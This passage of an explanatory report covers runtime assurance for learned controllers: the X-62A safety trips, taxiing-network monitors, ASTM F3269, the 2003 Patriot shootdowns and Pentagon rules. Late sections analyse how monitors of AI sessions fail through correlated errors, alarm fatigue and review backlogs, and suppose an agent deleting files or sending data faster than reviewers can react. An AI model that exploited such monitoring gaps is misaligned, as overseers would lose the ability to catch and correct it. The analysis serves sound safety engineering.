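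According to Kohler, the safety pilots did not have to use their switch during the dogfights. Kohler does not report how often they used it on the earlier flights, or how often the automatic trips disconnected an agent. Even if no human had intervened on any of the 21 flights, the 3/n rule would show only that a pilot would need to step in on fewer than about one flight in seven. The flights also tested different versions of the software, which changed by almost 5,000 lines per flight on average. Engineers sometimes updated it overnight and flew it the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

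So the record is weak evidence that any one agent is safe, but better evidence that the trips are valuable. Like the Auto GCAS monitor, the trips check the aircraft rather than its controller, so their decades of service remain relevant however much the agent changes. An official from the Research Laboratory's program told Edwards AFB that the trips were the key to the program's pace because they let the team fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours, without raising new airworthiness issues.

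The trips do not cover everything that matters in combat. An agent that stays inside every limit may still choose a hopeless maneuver or attack the wrong aircraft. The Air Force can find hopeless maneuvers by flying practice fights, but recognizing a wrong target requires information about the outside world that a limit on speed or acceleration does not contain.

The tests have since moved closer to operational use. In April 2026 an agent flew 27 intercepts against a T-38 trainer in eight flights, steering by live infrared data, according to AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*. A parallel program tested safety rules that keep an agent within limits set by its operator. DARPA (2026) announced that by July, learned software was also flying modified F-16s from the ordinary fleet, with a human supervising.

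### How engineers validate a monitor

If a monitor never raises an alarm, the system may be safe or the monitor may be broken. To tell the difference, engineers have to test the monitor on cases where it should act. They also need to test it on ordinary cases to count false alarms, and the two sets of tests must be designed differently.

The badly trained taxiing networks are an example of fault seeding, in which testers put a known defect into the monitored system to see whether the monitor catches the result. A weakness of this method is that real defects may not resemble the seeded ones. The position monitors reduce this problem because they check the aircraft's position rather than the fault inside the network. They respond the same way to a leftward drift whether poor training or a software error caused it. The tests must vary the drift itself, including its speed, direction and starting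 point on the runway, as well as the quality of the sensor data.

Engineers can also search for failures. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* applies VerifAI, a toolkit from Berkeley, to Boeing's taxiing network. Engineers describe a range of runway scenarios, the software looks for ones in which the system fails, and the engineers retrain the network on what it finds. A statistical model used by He and Schumann learns from each simulated run and proposes the next, concentrating on the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

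Such searches save a lot of time. Each simulated run takes about three minutes, so the 300,000 runs without a failure needed to support a failure-rate limit of 1 in 100,000 would take about 20 months on one simulator. But a search that looks for failures does not sample the conditions of real use, so the share of its runs that fail does not estimate the failure rate in service. Engineers need the search to find what can go wrong and a random sample to estimate how often it does.

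*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports a later, more aggressive test on the X-62A, using a barrier-function filter that blends the pilot's pitch and roll commands with those of a backup controller. During a week of flights with a human pilot, the filter completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to break the safety limits. Fourteen successes in routine flying would be weak evidence, because they are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 20%. A skilled pilot trying to break the limits makes each trial much more demanding, but the result still cannot be converted into a failure rate.

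Mathematical analysis can find a failure without a flight test. The Collins team's next project was a system for avoiding other aircraft, in which a neural network proposes an escape route. Cofer reports that an analysis tool confirmed that the network, as expected, always turned away from an aircraft flying dangerously close in the same direction. The tool also found a case in which the network did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. This analysis is practical for a network with a few numerical inputs, but not yet for a large one that takes images as input.

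The team again used an intentionally defective network for the demonstration. The monitor predicted the paths of both aircraft under the network's plan and under a conventional backup plan, then chose one.

Validation also has to cover the monitor's own inputs. For example, the teams blocked the camera on Boeing's test aircraft, and jamming GPS would be another such test. If a test series varies only the network's defects, the monitor's sensors will work perfectly in every run.

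### Monitors that fail together

Using several monitors helps most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose a system has two monitors, either of which can stop the aircraft, and each misses m = 1% of dangerous situations. If their misses are independent, both miss the same situation only 1 time in 10,000. Now suppose that a fraction β of each monitor's misses come from a cause that defeats both at once. The chance that both miss becomes

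β·m + ((1 − β)·m)².

If a shared cause accounts for 10% of each monitor's misses (β = 10%), the chance that both monitors miss is about 0.00108, or 1 in 925. Adding the second monitor then reduces misses by a factor of about 9, rather than the 100 expected if the two failed independently. A third monitor with the same weakness would barely help, because the chance that all three miss can't fall below β·m, or 1 in 1,000. Each added monitor also brings its own false alarms, so two that each raise them 1% of the time would stop the aircraft without cause nearly 2% of the time.

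The taxiing system's position monitors use satellite signals, camera images and measured accelerations, so few physical causes would disable all three. Tall buildings can block satellite signals and glare can blind the camera, but neither problem affects both. Of the three, the vision monitor is the least independent from the network it checks, because both need to see the painted line. Low sun or worn paint could mislead both at once.

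The software also links the monitors. Because the system resets the GPS position from the vision estimate, a vision error can pass into the GPS monitor and remain after the camera has recovered. The inertial monitor can also start with that error. Without the resets, the GPS and inertial estimates would drift until they were useless, so the designers had to give up some independence to keep the monitors accurate.

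The calculation above also assumes that either monitor can stop the aircraft. The Collins Aerospace selector instead uses one position estimate at a time, so the system can keep operating when a sensor drops out. It gives less protection against a sensor that is wrong but shows no sign of a fault. If a false GPS signal reports a small error, the selector will choose it over an accurate vision estimate that reports a larger one. Comparing the estimates could expose the conflict, but it would also cause more stops over harmless disagreements.

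Two versions of a learned component provide a weaker kind of diversity. For example, He and Schumann compared two networks trained for the same taxiing task. One was slightly biased when the aircraft was on one side of the centerline. The other did better there but made substantial errors far out on the opposite side. Their monitor can switch to whichever network does better in the current conditions, and uses a conventional fallback only if neither is good enough. Both networks still take their input from a camera, so a dirty lens could affect both.

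Hazard analysts look for shared causes of failure before flight. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a study involving the Air Force Research Laboratory, includes "common cause scenario" among its terms. On the X-62A, the trips and the safety pilot are fairly diverse safeguards, since a person looking out of the cockpit can notice things that no instrument measures. But a false instrument reading could lead to errors by both the trips and a pilot who relies on the display.

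### Why a network's confidence is weak evidence

Many networks produce a confidence score, which can help in judging whether to trust an answer when the input is like those in the training data. On unfamiliar inputs the score may be badly wrong, because it comes from the same learned parameters as the answer, and nothing in training fixed its value for those inputs.

A very small model shows the effect. Suppose a program learns to tell whether the aircraft is left or right of the centerline from a single measurement x, and all its training examples lie between −2 and 2. Its confidence in "right" is

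1/(1 + e^(−2x)).

The model's confidence is 98% at x = 2, the edge of the training data, and above 99.9999% at x = 10, far outside it. Confidence rises because the formula continues the trend it learned, even though the model has no evidence about inputs that far out. Large networks are more complicated, but they can also give confident answers to images unlike any they were trained on.

The confidence monitor in the taxiing system does better by checking whether the image is like the training data. For the network trained only on morning images, an afternoon image should fail this check even if the network produces a firm estimate. The check can still mislead, since the network may handle an unfamiliar image well or get a familiar one wrong. He and Schumann found that one set of training images covered aircraft taxiing normally from various starting positions, but not an aircraft entering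 halfway along the runway. Each image from such an entry might look ordinary on its own.

Collins Aerospace limited the role of the confidence monitor. The system uses it to help decide whether the aircraft can recover from a temporary slow or halt command, while the three position monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centerline. An error in the confidence monitor could therefore let the aircraft speed up too soon, but the position monitors would still be tracking that distance.

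### What ASTM F3269 requires

The Collins team based its design on F3269, a runtime assurance standard from the standards body ASTM International, mainly for unmanned aircraft. ASTM first published it in 2017, and the current version is *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes F3269 as the first set of certification recommendations for runtime assurance, and runtime assurance as the most likely near-term way to certify advanced controllers. In *Bridging the Gap*, Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues (2023) judge neural network controllers hard or impossible to certify by the usual route, the US military's airworthiness criteria.

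In the standard's vocabulary, the monitored system is the "complex function" and the fallback is the "recovery function". ASTM sets binding requirements for every component except the complex function:

| Component | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Input manager | Clean up unverified data and check all data for consistency before the other components use them |
| Monitor | Evaluate behavior continuously, detect that the aircraft is going to leave its safe state, and select a suitable fallback in time |
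| Switch | Take orders only from the monitor, and pass on the output of exactly one source at any moment |
| Recovery function | Use only verified data, be ready when selected, and keep the aircraft within its bounds |

If there are several monitors, an arbitrator has to resolve any conflict between them. The taxiing system's selector plays a similar role. Designers must also account for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery, and prevent harmful jolts when control switches. An acceptable false-alarm rate is only a recommendation, whereas the F-16's designers gave it higher priority.

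The standard uses "coverage" in a special sense. It means the set of operating conditions in which at least one monitor and at least one fallback are known to work. If M₁, M₂ and so on are the conditions that each monitor can handle, and R₁, R₂ and so on are those for each fallback, then

coverage = (M₁ ∪ M₂ ∪ …) ∩ (R₁ ∪ R₂ ∪ …).

Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who helped to revise the standard, explain in *ASTM F3269* that a designer who finds conditions the monitors and fallbacks don't cover has to add a monitor or fallback, or forbid operation in those conditions. For the taxiing aircraft, a long stretch of worn paint without GPS would be such a gap. The aircraft would have only its inertial estimate, which could become too inaccurate to use within a minute or so, and it would have to stop before then.

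These rules allow the complex function to be verified less thoroughly. Aviation authorities assign each function a design assurance level according to how bad its failure would be, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect on safety. Under F3269, as Nagarajan and colleagues describe it, the monitor, switch and fallback must meet the function's level. If a steering failure would be catastrophic, the monitor, switch and fallback need level A, but the network that steers does not.

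The chance of harm cannot exceed the chance that the protection fails when the complex function misbehaves. If that chance alone is small enough to meet the safety requirement, engineers don't need to prove anything about the function. One goal of the 2021 revision was to let them replace the function later with much less recertification. The X-62A team took a similar approach when it changed agents between flights.

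The protection saves effort only if it is easier to verify than the function it protects. Collins Aerospace warns that this may not hold for learned components, and its own design needed three position estimates, a selector and a contingency manager to check one network. A monitor for a task such as recognizing a pedestrian might itself have to be a vision network, which would be as hard to assure as the original.

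ASTM also advises designers not to use runtime assurance to make up for a poorly designed complex function. An unreliable function would trigger the fallback constantly, and an aircraft that keeps stopping on the runway is of little use, even if it never veers off.

Under F3269, a person may be either the unverified function or the fallback. In ground collision avoidance, an example in the standard, the pilot is the unverified function. Nagarajan and colleagues note that flight tests of experimental controllers usually reverse this, with a human safety pilot as the fallback. On the X-62A, the safety pilot was already in the cockpit watching for trouble, and the software stabilized the aircraft before the pilot took over. A person who takes over without that preparation needs time to understand the situation, and the designer has to count that time as part of the recovery.

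## The Patriot missile shootdowns of 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crews of the US Army's Patriot air defense batteries supervised software that could launch missiles. They relied on that software's display for most of what they knew about the airspace, whereas a safety pilot on the X-62A watches one aircraft and can look out of the cockpit. Within two weeks, Patriot missiles destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen.

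Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each track as an aircraft or a type of missile. The system fires only if an operator approves in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The software is the monitored system, the crew is the monitor, and the fallback is to hold fire or to abort a missile in flight. This fallback is worse than the F-16's pull-up, because holding fire against a real attack lets the attack through.

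### The Tornado

Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on March 23, 2003, the Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its display showed an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. It received no answer, and the crew fired. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between classification and impact.

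The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found errors at almost every stage. The Patriot software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile covered the many models available worldwide, and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The board thought the criteria should have covered only the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery's crew could not check for the simpler, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, because nobody had loaded the codes, although a complete loss of power in the transponder might have prevented a reply anyway. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach its headquarters only through a neighboring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the air traffic.

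The crew's check was also not independent of the software's. The lack of an IFF reply was one of the signs the software used to identify a hostile missile, so a crew that took the missing reply as confirmation was counting the same evidence twice. Waiting would have been a better test, since the board concluded that the software would probably then have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

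US investigators found no negligence. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the crew followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement. The fault therefore lay largely in the procedures and rules the Army had given its crews.

### The F/A-18

After the first shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before anything fired. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied Patriot crews since the late 1970s, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that units responded by keeping the software in automatic mode but putting their launchers on standby. The system could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

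The second shootdown happened under this arrangement on April 2, as two F/A-18s flew back to their carrier over central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarizes US Central Command's findings. One battery mistook a jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command center, which also labeled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery, nearer the front, also identified the track as a missile and judged that the missile was heading for the battery. Because each report seemed to confirm the others, operators at all three posts grew "increasingly confident" that they were detecting the same hostile missile. The command center then ordered the launch of two missiles.

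Hawley tells the last part differently. In this account, electromagnetic interference with the radar produced a false missile track. The officer in charge at the command center ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. Its missile's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found the F/A-18.

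The two accounts disagree about whether anyone meant to fire, but in both, the added posts gave confidence but no independent evidence. In Hawley's version, the improvised safeguard also had a flaw. Setting a launcher to ready had been a preparatory step, but with the software in automatic mode, it allowed the system to fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the missile in flight, because it judged that there was enough evidence by then to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts the crew ever knew it had fired at an F/A-18. According to the Washington Post, Central Command decided against disciplinary action.

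### Why the crews were weak monitors

A person has little time to check a classification in one minute, especially after hours or days of inactivity. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". US units deployed up to 40 batteries in the war and made only 11 engagements, so most crews probably never fired. Hawley argues that people are very poor at staying alert through long quiet stretches and that it is unreasonable to expect them to.

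Vane asked the laboratory to find out how the Army had reached this point. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports the results. The main problem was automation bias, an unwarranted reliance on automation that leads people to monitor it poorly and accept what it recommends. The Army had taught crews this bias through a Patriot culture of reacting quickly, engaging early and trusting the system without question. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach the crews' training. Units practiced fixed drills and judged crews ready for combat if they performed them well. The British board similarly found that the crew that shot down the Tornado was fully trained, but on generic threats, not on recognizing false alarms.

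Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were few friendly aircraft to hit. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using that mode. Crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War with apparent success, and the Army came to rely on it. Hawley had warned against relying on it in a 1992 paper, but the Army did not act on the warning. After the shootdowns, the laboratory published a version of that paper as *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), which explains that automation turns operators into supervisors, who tend to lose track of the situation and lose the skills they would need to take over. This makes them weak both as monitors and as a fallback.

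An inattentive operator blocks the shot in a mode that requires consent, but permits it in a mode that only allows a veto. This difference disappears if operators approve whatever the software proposes. After 35 years with Patriot, Hawley concluded that a badly trained crew makes any automated system "a de facto fully automated system".

The crews had little information for checking the software's classifications because friendly aircraft were poorly identified. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted identification friend or foe (IFF) system had performed very poorly. Training exercises had shown the same problem for years, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also found that links for sharing radar tracks between Patriot, Navy ships and surveillance aircraft were largely missing, so a battery could be "very much alone".

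### What changed afterward

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, first responded to the F/A-18 shootdown by taking away the units' authority to fire, even in self-defense. Every shot then needed specific approval. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for this, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from the war. No further shootdowns followed, but no more ballistic missiles came either, so those weeks are no evidence that the restriction was workable. It was still in place in 2017.

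The Army later replaced the standby arrangement with a feature named Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). The software still tracks and classifies, but an operator must explicitly consent before it engages. This separates getting ready from firing, two steps that the launcher switch had combined. The Army also added oversight of firing decisions and began to train crews on situations like those of 2003, including how to query the system about its classifications. The Royal Air Force recommended a radio check of every aircraft's IFF after takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

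The evidence on whether crews became better monitors is discouraging. Hawley's team got good results from a demonstration course built on repeated practice with hard cases. By 2011 the Army had done little to change how it taught, though units can now acquire the training equipment. After one later test, the Pentagon's director of operational testing wrote that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 Hawley reported that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley gives no count, so they may have become rarer, but the changes had not eliminated them.

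Friendly fire has also continued with other weapons. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 in December 2024, after what *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) describes as a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. In March 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait, and The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relays a report that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible. In December 2026 another American aircraft brought down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, according to *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (Toropin, 2026). If the Kuwaiti report is right, a pilot made the same kind of mistake as the Patriot crews, so less automation would not by itself prevent friendly fire.

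### Rare threats and common aircraft

Patriot also had to pick out a few enemy missiles among many friendly flights. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles in 30 days, amid some 41,000 coalition flights. All nine were successes or probable successes, and the panel rated the missile defense a substantial success overall. The two shootdowns amounted to only about one for every 20,000 flights, but they made up 2 of the 11 engagements by US units, or 18%. To keep wrongful engagements below 1% of the total, with nine real missiles, Patriot would have needed an error rate of about one in 450,000 flights.

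The same arithmetic applies to any monitor that looks for rare events. In an invented example, an AI service handles 1,000,000 sessions a day, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 99% of the harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 10 real alarms and 10,000 false ones a day, so only about one alarm in 1,000 is real.

A second check on the flagged sessions can greatly reduce false alarms if its errors are independent of the first monitor's. With the same accuracy as the first, it clears 99% of the 10,000 false alarms, leaving 100, and keeps nearly all the real ones. But if 10% of the false alarms have features that also cause errors in the second check, such as a novelist's questions about poisons, those 1,000 all stay flagged, along with 90 of the other 9,000.

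| Checks | False alarms | Real alarms | Share that is real | Review time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 10,000 | 9.9 | 1 in 1,000 | 834 hours |
| Second check, independent | 100 | 9.8 | 1 in 11 | 9 hours |
| Second check, 10% of false alarms shared | 1,090 | 9.8 | 1 in 110 | 92 hours |

Requiring two checks to agree slightly increases misses, from 0.1 to 0.2 harmful sessions a day, because a session is now missed if either check fails to flag it. In the taxiing example, by contrast, either monitor could stop the aircraft, so adding a second one reduced misses but increased false alarms. Which arrangement is better depends on whether misses or false alarms do more harm.

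The F/A-18 shootdown resembles an extreme version of the table's last row. If a second check shares all of the first one's errors, it rules out none of its false alarms, but people who believe the checks are independent will trust the result far more than they should.

### Reviewers as part of the monitor

A monitor that sends alarms to people prevents harm only if someone reads the alarm in time and recognizes it. The catch rate of the whole arrangement is therefore a product:

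share flagged × share reviewed in time × share recognized.

In the example with one monitor, reading all 10,000 alarms would take 104 people working eight hours a day. Twenty reviewers could read about 1,900. If they picked alarms at random, they would see about 2 of the 10 harmful sessions, so a monitor advertised as catching 99% of harmful sessions would be catching 19% at best. Ranking the alarms by severity would help only to the extent that the ranking is accurate.

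Alarm fatigue reduces the last factor. At this rate, a reviewer who reads 96 alarms a day sees a real one about every ten working days. The reviewer could clear every alarm unread and still be right 99.9% of the time, so overall accuracy is a useless measure. Managers need to know what share of the real alarms reviewers recognize, which they can estimate by slipping known harmful sessions into the queue. By the 3/n rule, if reviewers recognized all of 30 such sessions, managers could be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 10%. The test sessions have to be rare, because reviewers who see one every hour will be more alert than they are in ordinary work. They also have to differ from the training examples, because reviewers who have memorized those may recognize only familiar cases, much like Patriot crews that were good at their drills.

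The time available for review also has to be measured. An agent can delete files or send data within seconds, and a reviewer who needs five minutes cannot prevent that unless the agent waits. Companies that have people review flagged AI sessions face a choice like the one between Patriot's two modes. They can let the agent carry on until someone objects, in which case a backlog of alarms lets harmful actions through, or they can make it stop until someone approves, in which case the backlog delays legitimate work and puts reviewers under pressure to approve quickly. Pausing an agent usually does less harm than holding fire against a possible missile, so AI developers can require approval far more often than the Patriot crews could.

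## What Pentagon rules and guidebooks now require

In automatic mode, Patriot fits the Pentagon's current definition of an autonomous weapon because, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The definition comes from the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which is binding on the whole department. The directive requires monitoring of weapons in service, but mainly so that officials know when to test again. Full runtime assurance, which includes the power to override the system, appears in non-binding guidebooks.

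### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials verify that testers have tried the weapon under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that trained operators have clear procedures for switching its functions off. They also verify that a "monitoring regime" is in place to catch changes in the weapon's surroundings, data inputs or use that could contribute to failures, and that the developers have shown they can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behavior.

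Once the weapon is in service, its program collects data and tests every change to make sure critical safety features still work. The military service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing. A weapon whose algorithms, missions or targets change substantially needs both senior reviews again. This monitoring is after the fact and triggers a new test or review. It resembles the drift detection that the National Academies committee recommended in the same year.

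One design rule comes closer to runtime assurance. A weapon must complete its engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or ask an operator. Suppose a commander gives a drone 20 minutes to find and attack a tank within a five-kilometer circle. The drone can check both limits with a clock and a navigation receiver, and breaking off is a simple fallback. But neither limit helps if the drone mistakes a bus inside the circle for a tank. The directive also doesn't specify whether a separate, verified component must check the limits.

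The directive counts jamming, decoys and human error as causes of failure, along with software faults. Minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, so a weapon that never fires would not satisfy the rule. The F-16's designers made a similar choice when they ranked the mission above preventing collisions. The directive sets no figure for an acceptable level and leaves thresholds of risk and reliability to the Pentagon's research and engineering office.

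Some weapons are exempt from the senior reviews, including supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target objects rather than people. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit this description, so a new weapon like it could be fielded without either review, although it would still need the ordinary testing. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. Such a waiver would remove the officials' check that a monitoring regime is in place, but not the separate duty to monitor.

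Other systems fall outside the directive altogether, including cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles and anything that is not a weapon system. The directive therefore does not cover an agent that breaks into enemy networks, or a language model that suggests targets to an officer, unless the model is part of a weapon system.

Outsiders have little evidence of how well the reviews work. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 report in which the Congressional Research Service said it knew of no weapon that had gone through the senior review since the process was created in 2012. In January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to tell campaigners whether any weapon had gone through it since that report.

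### Proposals for change in 2026

The 2023 directive was still the governing policy in the summer of 2026, when the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed writing the directive's reviews into law. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argued that July for updating the directive's definitions. The main changes that year were in who manages autonomous systems. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems. Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported in December that its planners had received their first deadlines.

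The Senate committee's text, part of the annual defense bill, would go further than the directive on oversight in operation. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require:

- supervision by human operators, with a way to intervene or end an engagement
- fail-safe mechanisms that allow manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in control
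- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- a central repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses

The fallback in this list is for a person to take over. Patriot crews could do this in 2003, but they had little time and little independent information to act on. The repository may be the more valuable addition, especially if it also records hours of use, which were missing from the accident data that once set back the F-16's system.

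These provisions are not law. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two chambers' bills in mid-October, when the full House had passed its version and the Senate's had cleared committee.

### Runtime assurance as a test method

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" around the software under test, with the authority to intervene and steer the system to a fail-safe condition. The guidebook "is not a directive", according to its introduction, and its main readers are government test teams.

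The guidebook places runtime assurance under test execution, and most of the benefits it lists are for testers. A wrapper lets them try riskier maneuvers, recover the test vehicle when something goes wrong, restart quickly, and run any algorithm that fits the interface. The X-62A's safety trips worked this way when engineers changed the dogfighting software overnight. The guidebook also mentions monitors that stay with a system after fielding, but doesn't specify when a fielded system should have one.

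A deterministic wrapper always produces the same output for the same input, but that does not make it correct or easy to verify. A trained neural network can also be deterministic, and the guidebook allows machine learning in the part that detects anomalies, so a wrapper could be as hard to verify as the software inside it. The aviation standard F3269, by contrast, requires the monitor to meet the assurance level of the function it protects.

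The guidebook calls defining a safety boundary in many dimensions, and checking it in real time, "a significant challenge". In the F-16 dive, the boundary depends on height and descent speed. With 100 values of each, engineers would have to sort 10,000 combinations into safe and unsafe. A self-driving truck moving among people and other vehicles might need ten such quantities, which makes 100^10, or 10^20, combinations.

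Simulation, as in Auto GCAS, avoids such a table, but the guidebook also lists computing overhead as a drawback. A slow check also leaves less room to act. At 600 feet per second, a tenth of a second of delay uses up 60 feet of the 900-foot band in which the F-16's monitor must start its recovery.

The wrapper then needs verification of its own. The details are in an earlier document, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), published that February. In its version, a decision module chooses between a learned model and a less capable but more dependable alternative. Testers have to verify that:

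- the monitor can tell in real time when the learned model is dependable
- control switches to the alternative, and back, reliably and in time
- the alternative does the mission adequately when called on
- the parts do not interact in harmful ways
- a human fallback does not fail through fatigue, inattention, slow response or bias
- the whole arrangement works with the power and cooling available

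A program that adds a wrapper therefore has more tests to run, but it can run them more safely. The February guidebook advises testers to warn developers early about what this will cost.

### Evidence from systems in service

The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems says to expect that such systems will need testing after the military accepts them, because many of the worst failures are too rare to show up beforehand. Suppose a vehicle has a dangerous fault that appears once in 20,000 hours of use. The fault would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a 2,000-hour test program. In a fleet of 500 vehicles, each running 200 hours a year, it would appear about five times in the first year.

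Post-acceptance testing combines logs and user reports from the fleet with regular exercises in difficult scenarios and with red teams, which try to make the fielded system fail. It takes staff and money for as long as the system is in use, can disrupt operations, and creates data that an enemy would like to steal. It also finds some faults only after they have happened. A wrapper that stays on the vehicle could prevent harm from these faults, and each intervention would record a failure that testers had missed.

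An assurance case organizes such evidence into an argument. It starts with a claim about the whole system, divides it into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. For the taxiing aircraft, the main claim might be that it will not leave the runway. This would depend on claims that its position estimate is accurate to within 2 meters, that the monitor commands a stop in time and that the brakes work as assumed. The case also lists "defeaters", or reasons the argument might be wrong, such as worn paint on a stretch of runway without GPS.

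The guidebook acknowledges that it is hard to determine how much confidence a whole assurance case deserves. If the main claim depends on three smaller claims and each has 95% confidence, confidence in all three is at least 85%. With 20 such claims, it is about 36% if they are independent, and could be as low as zero if they are not. Large cases therefore need much stronger evidence for each claim, or must depend on fewer claims. A good runtime monitor can reduce the number of claims needed, because the argument then depends less on the learned software.

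The third practice, cognitive instrumentation, means recording a system's sensor readings, its internal model of its surroundings and the steps that led to a decision. If a vehicle brakes too late for a pedestrian, an ordinary runtime monitor would record only that the vehicle got too close. The fuller record may show whether the vehicle detected the pedestrian too late or detected them in time but responded wrongly. The first fault might call for more training data and the second for a different planning algorithm.

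This kind of record may still not explain a learned component, whose internal numbers have no obvious meaning, and it can contain more data than anyone can analyze. According to the guidebook, tools and resources for it are lacking. Developers must also build it into the system, so a test team that receives a finished product from a contractor may be too late to ask for it.

### Where language models fit

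The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems covers military systems that act physically in the world. It excludes business systems and decision aids for people, which rules out most uses of language models. A model that summarizes intelligence or drafts a plan is a decision aid. A coding agent acts on its own, but it also falls outside the guidebook's scope because it acts on files and programs.

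The Department of Defense guidebook on AI-enabled systems covers generative AI in principle, but it describes testing of it as "still in its infancy" and leaves the subject to future editions. It notes that people use these models for tasks the models were not trained to do, so testers may have to find out which tasks a model is reliable for, as well as how well it does a given one. Such guidebooks also age quickly. This one gives the size of Meta's largest Llama model as 70 billion parameters, although Meta had released one nearly six times as large seven months earlier.

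Its account of runtime assurance would also need changes to suit a language model. The decision module checks whether the current situation was rare in training, whether the input and output lie outside the ranges seen then, and whether a tiny change in the input would alter the output. These checks test whether the situation is familiar to the model, whereas the F-16's monitor checks whether the aircraft can still recover. Nearly every long prompt is new in its exact wording, so novelty alone would be a poor reason to switch. A harmful request can also be familiar, as a question about nerve agents may be to a model trained on a great deal of chemistry.

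The requirement that the alternative do the mission adequately also fits frontier AI poorly. When a monitor flags a coding agent's action, the usual fallback is to refuse or halt, which leaves the code unfinished. That may be acceptable in an office, but an air defense unit that relied on a model to sort incoming tracks would need a simpler system to take over the sorting.

The guidebook's advice on choosing what to measure carries over more easily. It describes a hypothetical detector for chemical attacks whose developers are rewarded only for catching attacks. Training then raises the false-alarm rate, possibly until troops can't use the detector. A contractor required only to catch a certain share of language model misuse would have the same incentive to accept false alarms.

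### The offices behind the rules

The directive gives the Pentagon's operational test office much of the work of overseeing weapons in service. The office sets standards for the data that programs collect after fielding, decides how much testing a changed weapon needs, and evaluates whether that testing was adequate. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office's staff cut to 46 people, about half the previous number. The Pentagon's budget request for fiscal year 2027 proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate committee's bill would make the office responsible for showing that autonomous weapons work against adversaries who adapt.

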